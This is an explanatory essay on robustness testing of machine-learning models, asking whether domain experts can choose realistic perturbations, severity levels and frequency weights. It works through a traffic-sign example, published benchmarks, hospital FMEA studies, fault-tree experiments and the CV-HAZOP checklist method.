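# Can domain experts specify the perturbations and severity levels a model will meet in deployment?

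## Test spaces, severity levels and the assumption about experts

Robustness testing measures how well a machine-learning model keeps working when its inputs get worse. A model that reads traffic signs may do very well on sharp daylight photographs but much worse on the same photographs with blur, fog or camera noise added. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) reported that drops in accuracy on naturally degraded images often reached 30 to 40 per cent for vision models of the time. Testers usually measure such drops with a benchmark, which applies a fixed list of disturbances, each at several strengths, to images or sentences with known answers.

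Many testing methods rely on a domain expert to choose the perturbations and their severity levels. A domain expert is someone with working knowledge of the application, such as a radiologist or a sensor engineer, rather than a machine-learning researcher. If these choices don't match the conditions, equipment and users in deployment well, a high test score is weak evidence of how the model will perform there.

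### A perturbation test, step by step

In an invented example, an image classifier in a delivery van labels traffic signs. It receives a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A tester runs the model on 1,000 correctly labeled photographs of signs and counts 950 right answers, an accuracy of 0.95. Then she blurs every photograph by the same small amount, runs the model again and counts 900. She needs no new labels, because a slightly blurred stop sign is still a stop sign.

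A perturbation is a defined change to a model's input, such as blur, that should leave the correct answer unchanged. A severity level is a numbered step in the strength of a perturbation, set by one or more parameters. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) give the example of rotation, with level 0 for no rotation, level 1 for rotation up to 10 degrees, and so on up to level 5. For sentences, they set the level by the number of edits, so level 3 for typos means three typos.

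With k perturbations p₁, …, pₖ, each perturbation pᵢ has its own set of severity levels Sᵢ. The test space is every way of picking one level from each set:

S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₖ

A setting, written σ, is one point in that space. If the van's tester uses three levels of blur (none, mild, severe) and two of fog (none, some), her space has 3 × 2 = 6 settings, including the clean one and severe blur in fog. The number of settings grows quickly as perturbations are added. CIFAR-10-C, a widely used benchmark of small photographs, has 15 perturbations with six levels each, counting "none", so combining them all gives 6^15, or about 470 billion, settings.

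The robustness score of a setting is the share of test inputs the model still classifies correctly under it:

r(σ) = (inputs classified correctly under σ) / (all test inputs)

In the van, r is 0.95 for the clean setting and 0.90 for mild blur. These values come from comparing the model's answers with the correct label. Comparing them with the model's own earlier answers would measure stability, and a stable model can be useless. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that answers "dogs" to every picture. No perturbation changes its answer, but it is wrong about every picture that doesn't show dogs.

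### Natural disturbances and deliberate attacks

Researchers use "robustness" for two different properties. Natural robustness concerns disturbances that arise in ordinary use, such as rain, a dirty lens or hurried typing. Adversarial robustness concerns changes designed to make the model fail, which are often too small for a person to notice.

The two call for different arithmetic. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as an average. Draw a corruption c at random, with probabilities that approximate its real-world frequency, and take the expected accuracy of the classifier f on corrupted images:

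E over c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

where x is an image and y its correct label. The adversarial counterpart is a minimum, the lowest accuracy that any added change δ can produce while its size stays below a small budget b:

min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

An attacker finds the minimum by searching against the model, and knowledge of weather or lenses does little to help with that search. The average depends on which corruptions occur in the application and how often. The question about domain experts is therefore about natural disturbances.

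Which of the two matters can depend on small details of the application. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) compare two neural networks that classify medical images to detect disease, but whose robustness tests have almost nothing in common. One looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it against six kinds of adversarial attack. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones.

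### What the testers assume

TestifAI is a tool that predicts accuracy under three or four simultaneous perturbations from tests with one or two. Users first specify the test space by picking perturbations and severity levels from a ready-made set or supplying their own functions. Arif and colleagues write that the tool "assumes that domain experts specify perturbations and severity levels that reflect their deployment environment", so they do not assess whether the space is valid for the model's application. They offer automatic measures of input quality as a rough proxy, but a user still needs domain expertise to pick the cut-off.

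This is an ordinary division of labour, and Arif and colleagues deserve credit for stating it openly. They cite the benchmarks CIFAR-10-C, MNIST-C (handwritten digits) and CURE-TSD (traffic signs) as precedents. They also say that the tool is better suited to refining a given family of perturbations than to discovering new ones. But much depends on the assumption about experts. The tool's prediction error is measured against exhaustive testing of the same user-chosen space, so even a prediction with no error would reflect any mistakes the user made in choosing that space.

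Choosing which perturbations to test may be difficult. In *Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision*, Gojić, Vincan and colleagues (2023) say that natural robustness is hard to achieve partly because it is difficult to predict which shifts will occur. Tamponi and colleagues think that the use case, the data and the type of model can guide the selection, but they see no unambiguous way to define the relevant perturbations, partly because deployment can bring kinds of uncertainty that nobody anticipated. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness but, as Tamponi and colleagues point out, it gives no parameters, metrics or thresholds, so for now the choice is left to the provider.

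### Five ways for the assumption to fail

The plainest failure is a missing perturbation. The van's engineer lists blur and fog and does not think of glare from a low sun. No amount of testing inside her space will then reveal how the classifier does in glare. (She might have left it out on purpose, if the manufacturer excludes glare from the operational design domain, the declared set of conditions under which the system is meant to work. The sun will still be low in the evening.)

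She may also list the right perturbation with the wrong severity range. The blur scores will overstate the model's robustness if her strongest blur is weaker than the blur a vibrating windscreen mount produces, and understate it if her strongest blur is far stronger than anything the camera can produce. An expert can offer definite limits here, because the equipment often sets them. Arif and colleagues mention, for example, that a camera's focal range might bound the zoom levels worth testing.

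Tests can also miss combinations of perturbations. Arif and colleagues give the example of a lane-detection model that may handle fog or motion blur alone but fail when both are present. A full test space includes the pair, but a tester who runs each perturbation separately, as many benchmarks do, never tests it. An engineer can understand both fog and blur well without having considered how often they occur together, such as when a van brakes hard on a foggy morning.

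Wrong weights are a less visible problem, because the overall figure can mislead even when the list of conditions is perfect. An operational profile states how often each condition occurs in use, as weights that sum to one. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define it as the specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies, and they tell testers to select test cases in proportion to those frequencies. If testers do so strictly at random, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate in the field, provided that nobody changes the software afterwards. Musa and Ackerman say that engineers have to ask customers and users for the frequencies, and may need special studies of existing systems.

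Robustness benchmarks mostly ignore how often each perturbation occurs in the real world. Hendrycks and Dietterich include that frequency in their definition of robustness, but not in their score for ImageNet-C, their benchmark of corrupted photographs. For each of 15 corruption types, they add up a model's errors over five severity levels and divide by the errors of AlexNet, an older network. They then take the unweighted average of the 15 ratios. ResNet-50, which has a 23.9 per cent error rate on clean images, scores 76.7, meaning its errors came on average to about 77 per cent of AlexNet's. The score is useful for comparing networks, but a van manufacturer could not work out from it how often ResNet-50 would be wrong on the road.

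The last failure is to include inputs in the test space that could not occur in deployment or that no longer have a correct answer. If a stop sign is blurred into a grey smudge, for example, nothing in the image supports the label "stop". A model that gets the image wrong has shown no weakness that matters in use, but the tester still records an error.

### From robustness scores to a deployment score

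The five failures do not cost the same, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let w(σ) be the weight of a setting in the true operational profile. Let u be the combined weight of all conditions that the tests omit, and q the model's accuracy on them. The accuracy the model will have in use, its deployment score, is then

D = Σ w(σ) · r(σ) + u · q, where Σ w(σ) + u = 1

Zhao and colleagues use the same kind of sum to calculate the probability of error. They divide the whole input space into small cells, each with a single correct label, and weight the error rate in each cell by the cell's share of the operational profile. Because the cells cover every input, the sum needs no remainder. An expert's list of conditions nearly always leaves one, and the tests provide no information about that part of the score, u · q.

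In the van example, suppose the tester has four robustness scores, but nobody listed glare. Suppose glare makes up 5 per cent of real use, and the model's accuracy under it is 0.30. All the figures are invented.

| Condition | Accuracy | Equal weights | Engineer's profile | True profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.760 |
| Mild blur | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.1425 |
| Severe blur | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.038 |
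| Fog | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0095 |
| Glare (unlisted) | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Weighted score | | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Equal weights give a score of 0.74, which would apply to a van that has bad weather or a bad picture half the time. The engineer's profile gives 0.92. The true profile also gives glare a weight of 0.05, so her four weights each shrink by a twentieth and the score is 0.95 × 0.924 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 0.89.

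The drop in accuracy from 0.92 to 0.89 is more serious than it looks. Out of 1,000 signs, the classifier misreads about 107, 35 of them in glare. Glare takes up a twentieth of the driving and is missing from the test plan, yet it causes about a third of the mistakes. The table also doesn't show that the engineer has scores for only four of the six settings in her space. Leaving out the other two amounts to assuming that a blurred picture in fog never happens.

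Mistakes in the weights are easier to reason about. If fog takes up 11 per cent of the driving instead of 1 per cent, at the expense of clean conditions, the engineer's figure of 0.92 falls by 0.10 × (0.95 − 0.50), or 0.045. The loss is proportional to the misplaced weight and to the gap in accuracy between the two conditions. *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates* found instead that error grows nonlinearly with errors in the profile. That result comes from models that forecast software failures, run on randomly generated program graphs, and it probably should not be applied to a simple weighted average.

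There are also reasons to use equal weights. Zhao and colleagues note that developers normally collect balanced data because they want the model to do well on every category of input, especially when the operational profile is unknown or likely to change. A frequency-weighted score also treats all errors as equally harmful. Fog makes up only 1 per cent of the van's use, so errors in fog barely affect its score, but a missed stop sign in fog may do more harm than a dozen misread parking signs in sunshine.

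The engineer could partly protect herself without thinking of glare if she knew u, the total weight of the conditions she omitted. Accuracy on those conditions lies somewhere between 0 and 1, so if they made up 5 per cent of use and her other figures were right, the deployment score would be between 0.88 and 0.93. At 20 per cent the range would be 0.74 to 0.94, too wide to be much use. But her list of known conditions gives her no estimate of u.

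The omission can also change which model she buys. A rival classifier might have accuracies of 0.93 on clean images, 0.89 in mild blur, 0.75 in severe blur and 0.70 in fog. With equal weights, the rival scores higher than the original, 0.82 to 0.74. With the engineer's profile, it scores slightly lower, 0.915 to 0.924, so she keeps the original. But if the rival's accuracy in glare is 0.60, it scores higher on the real roads, 0.899 to 0.893.

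## How published benchmarks choose their perturbations

The van's engineer can take her list of perturbations from a published benchmark instead of drawing up her own, but her results will then depend on how somebody else chose the list. Papers that introduce benchmarks tend to describe each perturbation carefully but explain in only a sentence or two why it was included.

### ImageNet-C and its 15 corruptions

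Hendrycks and Dietterich sorted the corruptions in ImageNet-C into four groups and briefly explained each. Medical researchers later borrowed much of their list.

| Group | Corruptions | Some of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Gaussian noise can appear in low light; bit errors can cause impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Motion blur appears when the camera moves quickly |
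| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Frost forms when ice crystals coat a lens or window |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Pixelation occurs when software enlarges a low-resolution image |

Most of the explanations give a physical cause, but a few describe only the effect. For example, elastic transformations "stretch or contract small image regions", with no account of when a camera would produce one. Hendrycks and Dietterich call the whole set "frequently encountered in natural images", but they give no counts to support this and do not mention asking camera engineers or anyone else who works with bad pictures.

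Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a fixed list of corruptions so that researchers could not pick the ones that made their own models look good. They also wanted to measure how models perform on corruptions they were not trained on, so they discouraged training on the 15 types and supplied four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for use during development. A list that represents unforeseen corruptions in general only has to be varied, so for this purpose it may not matter much whether the 15 types match a particular deployment. But they also claim in their abstract that ImageNet-C shows which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications. That holds for a given application only if the 15 corruptions resemble what goes wrong there.

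The handwritten-digit benchmark *MNIST-C* (2019) started with 31 corruptions from earlier literature and tested convolutional networks (a standard type of image classifier) on all of them before settling on 15. One of the 15 inverts the pixels in a vertical stripe down the middle of the image, and another runs an edge detector over the digit. Neither is an obvious effect of a post-office scanner. The paper counts it as a strength that simple training tricks do not solve the benchmark, which makes sense if the aim is to compare training methods. But how hard a corruption is for a network has little to do with how often it happens.

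### The same list on medical images

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) mostly studies deliberate attacks, but it also introduces Robust-Benchmark, a dataset of ordinary disturbances. The dataset applies 14 perturbations to photographs of skin lesions and retinas and to chest X-rays. These perturbations include snow and spatter. In ImageNet-C's documentation, spatter represents rain or mud on a lens.

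The design follows ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P, in which a disturbance changes from frame to frame in a short sequence. Xu and colleagues point out that both datasets are widely used, and they hope theirs will serve as a general standard for medical models. Their description of the design gives no medical reason for any of the 14 perturbation types. Small rotations and shifts are still believable, because patients don't always stand square to the X-ray plate. Snow is not believable on an X-ray. Its white flecks might stand in for dust in the equipment, but nobody makes that argument. The score is the share of steps at which the model's answer changes from one frame to the next. Every sequence has equal weight, so changed answers under snow count against a model as much as changed answers under a slight tilt.

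One of the five authors worked in a university radiology department, so a medical affiliation on the title page is weak evidence that anyone checked the list of perturbations against what happens in a clinic.

### Lists built for one domain

For traffic signs, the van's engineer could turn to CURE-TSD, a dataset that predates ImageNet-C. CURE-TSD holds around 1.7 million images from real roads and a simulator, according to *CURE-TSR* (2017), which introduced a companion set of cropped signs. Its makers thought that two older sign datasets covered too few difficult conditions and did not record which condition affected each picture. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) justifies the choice of conditions on the grounds that they "can naturally occur in real-world environments and systems", unlike many adversarial examples.

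*Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019) also compares some of CURE-TSD's conditions with pictures from other sources. It shows the dataset's haze next to haze from another sign dataset, its shadows next to shadows from two more, and its rain and snow next to pictures from an image search. This is useful evidence that the conditions exist and look roughly right. It doesn't show how common they are, because an image search returns whatever people chose to upload. It also can't reveal an omitted condition, because a search for pictures of snow will not turn up low sun.

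For *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) built a separate list of perturbations for each kind of medical image and dropped snow, frost and fog. They took 12 public datasets covering nine imaging methods and looked up the artefacts (flaws that equipment or handling introduces) that other researchers had reported for each. Tissue slides get air bubbles and stain deposits. Photographs of skin lesions get the black corners that a dermatoscope leaves and characters from the camera's overlay. Breast ultrasound gets speckle noise, which scattered sound waves cause.

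Of the 18 types of corruption in MedMNIST-C, 13 are also in ImageNet-C or among its four spare types. The other five are stain deposits, bubbles, black corners, characters and gamma correction, a brightness adjustment common in X-ray imaging. MedMNIST-C applies JPEG compression and pixelation to all 12 datasets, for no reason specific to any one of them.

Di Salvo and colleagues do not mention asking clinicians. The literature may be a fair substitute, since a published study of artefacts in retinal scans can draw on more scans than one ophthalmologist remembers. But someone still has to compile a list from the literature and can make mistakes in doing so. For retinal photographs, their text describes Gaussian and defocus blur as frequent, but their overview table lists defocus and motion blur. Researchers may also write about an artefact because it is interesting or because they have a way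 to remove it, so a well-documented artefact may not be common.

Their results show that the choice of corruptions can change how a model compares with others. On the digital corruptions, ResNet-50's error was 177 per cent of AlexNet's, so the newer network looked much worse. On the corruptions specific to each imaging task it was 95 per cent, so ResNet-50 looked slightly better. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because only eight of the 12 datasets have task-specific corruptions. Overall, ResNet-50 came last of the five networks, although it had beaten the VGG networks, another older family, on ImageNet-C. Di Salvo and colleagues suspect that the size of the training sets explains this reversal, so it can't be attributed entirely to the new list of corruptions.

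They also argue that domain knowledge helps in training, but their evidence for this is weak. They trained a network on images with their own corruptions, and its average AUC (a score of how well it separates the classes) on corrupted test images rose by 9.2 points, from 84.1. RandAugment, a generic method that applies random image changes with no medical content, gained 3.9. But their network had trained on the same types of corruption that it met in the test. When they trained it on some categories of corruption and tested it on the others, the gain fell to 4.0, only 0.1 points more than RandAugment's. Both comparisons also use the benchmark's own corruptions, so neither can show whether those corruptions match the ones found in a hospital.

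### Following the input to the model

A tester can also build a list by following the input on its way to the model and asking what could go wrong at each stage. For a picture or a sound, the stages are the source (a faded sign), the environment (fog), the sensor (defocus) and the transmission (JPEG compression). For a typed instruction, the source is a person, who may misspell words. The order of the stages is also useful, because fog affects the scene before the lens blurs the image.

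Sorting ImageNet-C in this way puts fog and snow under the environment, most of the noise and blur under the sensor, and JPEG compression under the transmission. None of the 15 corruptions, except possibly elastic transformations, happens to the object itself, yet a van will meet signs that are faded, bent or covered in stickers. The exercise is therefore a decent prompt, but it only shows the engineer where to look.

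Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, use a similar scheme for robots. They test vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce the movements of a robot arm, on 40 simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. They sort 22 perturbations by the point where each one enters the system:

- Ten affect vision, such as motion blur, shadow or a splash of coffee on the lens.
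- Four affect language, such as typos or an extra, distracting instruction.
- Three affect proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper.
- Three affect the commands on their way to the arm, such as a delay.
- Two affect the scene, such as an irrelevant object on the table.

Chen and colleagues say they chose their perturbations for "deployment relevance", meaning that each one represents a kind of failure that a robot in use could face. They cite no failure logs or surveys of robot operators when they set out this principle. Two of the seven authors work at a robotics company, so practical experience may well have shaped the list, but readers cannot tell which items came from it.

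All 22 perturbations count equally in the overall score, so the ten vision perturbations make up 45 per cent of it and the two scene perturbations make up 9 per cent. Chen and colleagues use equal weights to make comparisons transparent and reproducible, but they acknowledge that a deployment with frequent communication delays may need a different emphasis from one with poor visibility. They therefore also report results for each perturbation, so that readers can look up the conditions that concern them.

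Those separate results can change which model a buyer chooses. The model π0.5 has the best overall score, keeping 64.6 per cent of its normal success rate under perturbation, against 62.3 per cent for TBD-VLA. But under motion blur alone, π0.5 keeps 34.4 per cent and TBD-VLA about 68 per cent. Someone whose robot has a fast-moving camera should probably choose TBD-VLA.

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests tool-calling agents, which are language models that pick a software tool, fill in its inputs and interpret the result. It groups perturbations into four families based on the part of a tool call they affect. Interface perturbations give a tool an opaque name or a vague description, or make two tools hard to tell apart. User-intent perturbations make the request indirect, incomplete, cluttered or contradictory. Output perturbations damage or remove what the tool returns, or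 add a competing answer. Runtime perturbations include timeouts and unclear error messages.

Across seven models, average success was 0.98 on undisturbed tasks. It fell to 0.92 with interface perturbations, 0.77 with user-intent perturbations, 0.69 with runtime perturbations and 0.46 with output perturbations. The overall score weights the four perturbation families equally, and the benchmark has no data on how often real tools return damaged output.

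Zheng and colleagues avoided live services because those services change, which would make the results impossible to reproduce. They wrote 40 tools themselves and built the tasks from templates, using a GPT model to help vary the wording. They acknowledge that real services add authentication, rate limits, lasting side effects and vendor-specific error messages, which an engineer who runs such a service might well have listed first. They expect the general pattern to carry over to live services, but not the exact success rates.

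### Distance bounds and realistic priorities

Some robustness tests allow any small change to the input, whether or not it would occur in practice. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* that biomedical foundation models need better tests. These models are large, trained on biomedical or healthcare data, and can serve many tasks.

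Xian and colleagues looked at over 50 of these models and counted the robustness tests each had received. About 31.4 per cent had received none. The most common evidence, for 33.3 per cent, was consistent performance on several datasets. They consider this a convenient stand-in rather than a rigorous test, because how the datasets are related is generally unknown. Only 9.8 per cent had results on data from external sites, 5.9 per cent on shifted data and 3.9 per cent on synthetic data. These percentages are consistent with a total of 51 models, so two models would have had results on synthetic data.

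A distance-bound test is a search of the adversarial kind, with a limit on how far the changed input may be from the original. For text, the distance is usually the edit distance, the number of characters that somebody would have to insert, delete or replace. For images it is often the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. A priority-based test starts from disturbances that people expect in use. Xian and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two models:

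| Model | Distance-bound test | Priority-based test |
|---|---|---|
| Reads patients' health records | Any change to the text within an edit-distance limit | Misspelled or substituted biomedical terms |
| Reads MRI scans of the brain | Any change to the pixels within a Euclidean limit | Common imaging artefacts and organ distortions |

The distance between an original input and its perturbed version is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. Changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg takes one edit and may change the right answer, whereas replacing "paracetamol" with "acetaminophen", the American name for the same drug, takes many edits and keeps the meaning the same. Similarly, a patient lying slightly crooked in the scanner can alter a large share of the pixels without altering the diagnosis.

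Xian and colleagues would keep distance bounds. Tests based on these bounds overlap with tests based on priorities, since many ordinary typos fall within a small edit distance, and the simpler setting lets researchers prove statistical guarantees. Distance bounds also need very little input from a domain expert, while priority-based tests need much more because someone has to know what the priorities are.

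Xian and colleagues wrote two example priority lists, one for a pharmacy chatbot and one for a system that drafts reports on MRI scans. The MRI list includes data from the four leading scanner vendors, which a tester can easily check. It also includes "common imaging artifacts", but the tester still needs someone who knows which ones are common. Xian and colleagues want the research community to endorse such lists and the people affected to take part in testing, both of which should help. But for efficiency, they consider it sufficient to cover "commonly anticipated" causes of failure. That could still leave gaps, since the van's engineer covered everything she anticipated and her list left out glare.

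### Who chose, and on what grounds

In all the benchmarks above, the builders also chose the perturbations. The design descriptions of ImageNet-C, Robust-Benchmark, MedMNIST-C, LIBERO-MOR and ToolRobustBench do not mention any outside domain expert who wrote or checked the list of perturbations, or any count of how often the conditions occur in use. Some of the builders may be experts themselves. It is hard to say who the domain expert would be for tool-calling agents, because researchers who study the agents know a lot about how they fail, while the companies that run the tools know what the tools return.

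This weakens the precedents that TestifAI cites for letting domain experts define the test space. CIFAR-10-C, for example, is a version of ImageNet-C with smaller images, so its perturbations were chosen by two machine-learning researchers who wanted variety. Its success as a benchmark is very weak evidence of how well a radiologist or a sensor engineer would specify perturbations for deployment.

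| Benchmark | Who chose | Stated grounds | Field data used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE-TSD | Its makers | Conditions that can occur naturally on the road and in the equipment | Pictures from other datasets and image search, for comparison |
| ImageNet-C | Hendrycks and Dietterich | Common in natural images; varied | None described |
| Robust-Benchmark | Xu and colleagues | Follows ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P | None described |
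| MedMNIST-C | Di Salvo and colleagues | Artefacts reported for each imaging method | Second-hand, through published studies |
| LIBERO-MOR | Chen and colleagues | Relevance to deployment; coverage of each point of entry | None described; all tests run in a simulator |
| ToolRobustBench | Zheng and colleagues | Coverage of each stage of a tool call | None; the authors wrote the tools themselves |

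## How completely experts list the conditions that cause failure

The benchmark papers give little evidence of how complete their lists are. There is better evidence from medicine and engineering, where experts have long had to list in advance what could go wrong, and a few researchers have checked those lists. Most of those experts were not considering the inputs to a machine-learning model, so the findings only partly apply here.

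### Two hospital teams and the same two drugs

Hospitals adopted failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) from the aerospace and car industries. A team maps a process and lists the ways each step could fail. It then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and detectability. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk number, which it uses to decide what to fix first.

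For *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012), Shebl, Franklin and Barber recruited two teams in 2009 from two large teaching hospitals in the same English health trust. Fourteen staff from several professions took part. Each team separately analysed how its hospital prescribed, gave and monitored two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin.

*Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) summarizes the results of two teams that each found about 50 possible failures, only 17 of which were on both lists. The teams named 21 and 32 causes, with ten in common. They disagreed on the five most important failures, and the risk numbers totaled 1,165 for one team and 4,518 for the other.

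The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. The first team found 17 of the second team's 50 failures, or 34 per cent. If the first team's own 50 failures are also 34 per cent of all failures, the total is 50 / 0.34, or about 147. The two lists together contain 50 + 50 − 17 = 83 different failures, so about 64 would be on neither list. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

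The estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to find. The second assumption is surely false. Obvious failures end up on both lists, which raises the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. But the teams may also have described the same failure in different words, and practice may differ between hospitals, either of which would make the total too high. The figure of 64 is very uncertain, but the true number is unlikely to be close to zero.

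The van's engineer could try this with a colleague. If each independently listed ten conditions and eight matched, the formula would give a total of 12.5, so their joint list of 12 would be nearly complete. If only four matched, the total would be 25, and nine of those would be on neither list. She still wouldn't know how often those nine occur, so she couldn't work out their weight, u.

### The lists against the incident reports

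Shebl and colleagues also compared the teams' lists with three years of the trust's incident reports from the two hospitals. They found 52 reports about the two drugs, of which 22 met their criteria, which excluded children and dialysis patients, for example. Thirteen of the 22 (59 per cent) were of a type the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions that gave the wrong route.

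Neither team had listed the most commonly reported failure, which was that a patient did not get a dose. The teams did understand the process, however. One of the researchers followed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks and watched nurses prepare and give the drugs, and she recorded the same main steps the teams had mapped.

The teams had missed only two of the kinds of failure in the reports, but those two accounted for 41 per cent of the incidents. Glare in the van had similarly been a small omission that accounted for a large share of the failures.

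With only 22 incidents, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval around the 59 per cent runs from about 39 to 77 per cent. Incident reports are also a poor record of what happens. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a reporting system captured only about 6 per cent of the adverse events found in a review of patients' records. If staff notice an omitted dose more easily than a miscalculated one, omitted doses will be overrepresented in the reports.

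The teams' frequency estimates did not match the reports either. The teams expected most of the failures to recur at least once a month, while the staff who filed the reports mostly expected them to recur about once a year. With so few errors reported, both could be right. An engineer who asks experts for the weights in an operational profile will probably have similar trouble checking the answers.

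A review by colleagues might have caught the gaps. Shebl and colleagues sent the results to the 56 people who had been invited to join the teams but had not taken part, and reminded them weekly for three weeks. Only three replied, all senior doctors, but one of them pointed out important omissions, such as checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

These percentages should not be applied to lists of perturbations. Many people handle a drug before it reaches a patient, and the conditions that degrade an image may be fewer and easier to list. But the hospital teams also had advantages that a benchmark's builders may lack, since they knew the work firsthand, came from several professions and followed a set procedure. Sensor engineers would probably also produce different lists depending on who took part, and they too could leave out something common.

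### Noticing what a list leaves out

Experts often review a list that someone else has written. For example, a radiologist might receive TestifAI's set of perturbations and be asked whether anything is missing.

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how well people allow for gaps in a list of causes. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, mischief, and all other problems.

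*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the details. One group of college students saw the whole tree, and two other groups saw it with three branches removed. All the students estimated how many of every 100 failed starts belonged to each branch. The instructions warned them that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

When the starting, ignition and mischief branches were removed, their share should have moved to "all other problems", raising that category from 0.078 to 0.468 of all failures. The students gave it only 0.140 and spread the rest over the branches still listed. Fischhoff and colleagues then repeated the test with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

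| Group | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" as it should have been | "Other" as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 0.078 | 0.468 | 0.140 |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 0.078 | 0.611 | 0.227 |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 0.060 | 0.441 | 0.215 |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, but their figures suggest the mechanics did somewhat better than that. The mechanics should have added 0.381 to "other" and added 0.155, or 41 per cent of the right amount, while students who saw the same tree added 16 per cent. The groups were small, with 16 mechanics on the cut tree and 13 on the full one. But a later experiment, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people with more domain knowledge adjusted too little, though they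 were more accurate and less biased than people with less.

The share given to "other" is similar to u, the weight of everything a test plan omits. The mechanics estimated this share at about half of what it should have been. If the van's engineer says that unlisted conditions make up 10 per cent of use, and she underestimates by the same factor, the true share would be about 20 per cent and the range for her deployment score would widen from 0.83–0.93 to 0.74–0.94.

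In another study, people who saw a fault tree with branches removed also judged a car less likely to fail to start overall. Similarly, a short list of perturbations might make a model look safer even before anyone tests it.

Slovic and colleagues attribute many errors of this sort to availability, the habit of judging an event likely when examples come easily to mind. In their other studies, people overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as homicide and underestimated deaths from undramatic ones such as diabetes. Experts may forget omitted doses and low sun on a windscreen because these are also undramatic, although the hospital study did not test this explanation.

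The mechanics judged a fault tree that someone else had drawn and pruned, so their results don't show how complete a list they would have written themselves.

### Guide words and computer vision

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team works through a fixed set of prompts meant to compensate for the limits of memory. Engineers developed the method in the 1970s, and it is now common in the process industries. The team takes each part of a system, lists its parameters, and applies short guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to every parameter. The team then asks what each combination could mean and what harm could follow.

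Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP* (2015), were the first to apply an extensive HAZOP to computer vision. They proceeded in five steps:

1. They modelled vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, crosses a medium such as air, meets objects and reaches a camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. A hazard is anything that loses information along the way.
2. They divided the model into seven locations: light sources, the medium, single objects, interactions between objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm.
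3. They chose parameters for each location, 52 in all. The medium has five: transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles.
4. They chose 17 guide words. Seven are standard in any HAZOP, five concern space (such as "close" or "remote") and five concern time (such as "early" or "late").
5. Several people separately went through every combination of parameter and guide word, wrote down what it could mean, and worked out the consequences and hazards. They then compared and discussed their answers.

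The van's engineer could fill in a row as follows. The location, parameter and guide word come from CV-HAZOP, and the rest is invented for the van.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Location | Medium, here the air between the sign and the camera |
| Parameter | Transparency |
| Guide word | Less |
| Meaning | The air lets through less light than expected |
| Consequence | Contrast falls, and falls further for distant signs |
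| Hazard | The symbol on a distant sign is too faint to read |
| Test condition | Fog at several densities, with signs at several distances |

She already had fog on her list, but the row adds distance, which she had not considered. For the same parameter, the guide word "temporal aperiodic", which means irregular changes over time, might suggest spray that comes and goes as lorries pass. The guide word "no" gives air that lets no light through, which she can discard because the picture would have no correct label.

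The guide word "where else" might have led the engineer to include glare. Zendel and colleagues illustrate it with light that reaches the sensor from an unexpected direction, and having to write an entry for it could well have made her think of the low sun. In the hospitals, applying the guide word "no" to giving a dose leads directly to the omitted dose. Both are much easier to see in hindsight.

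The 52 parameters and 17 guide words make 884 combinations. Some had no sensible meaning and some had several, and the final checklist had 947 entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that the work involved nine computer vision experts over one year. An FMEA in healthcare takes much less work. Westgard quotes an average of eight people meeting eight times for an hour and a half, or 96 hours of staff time.

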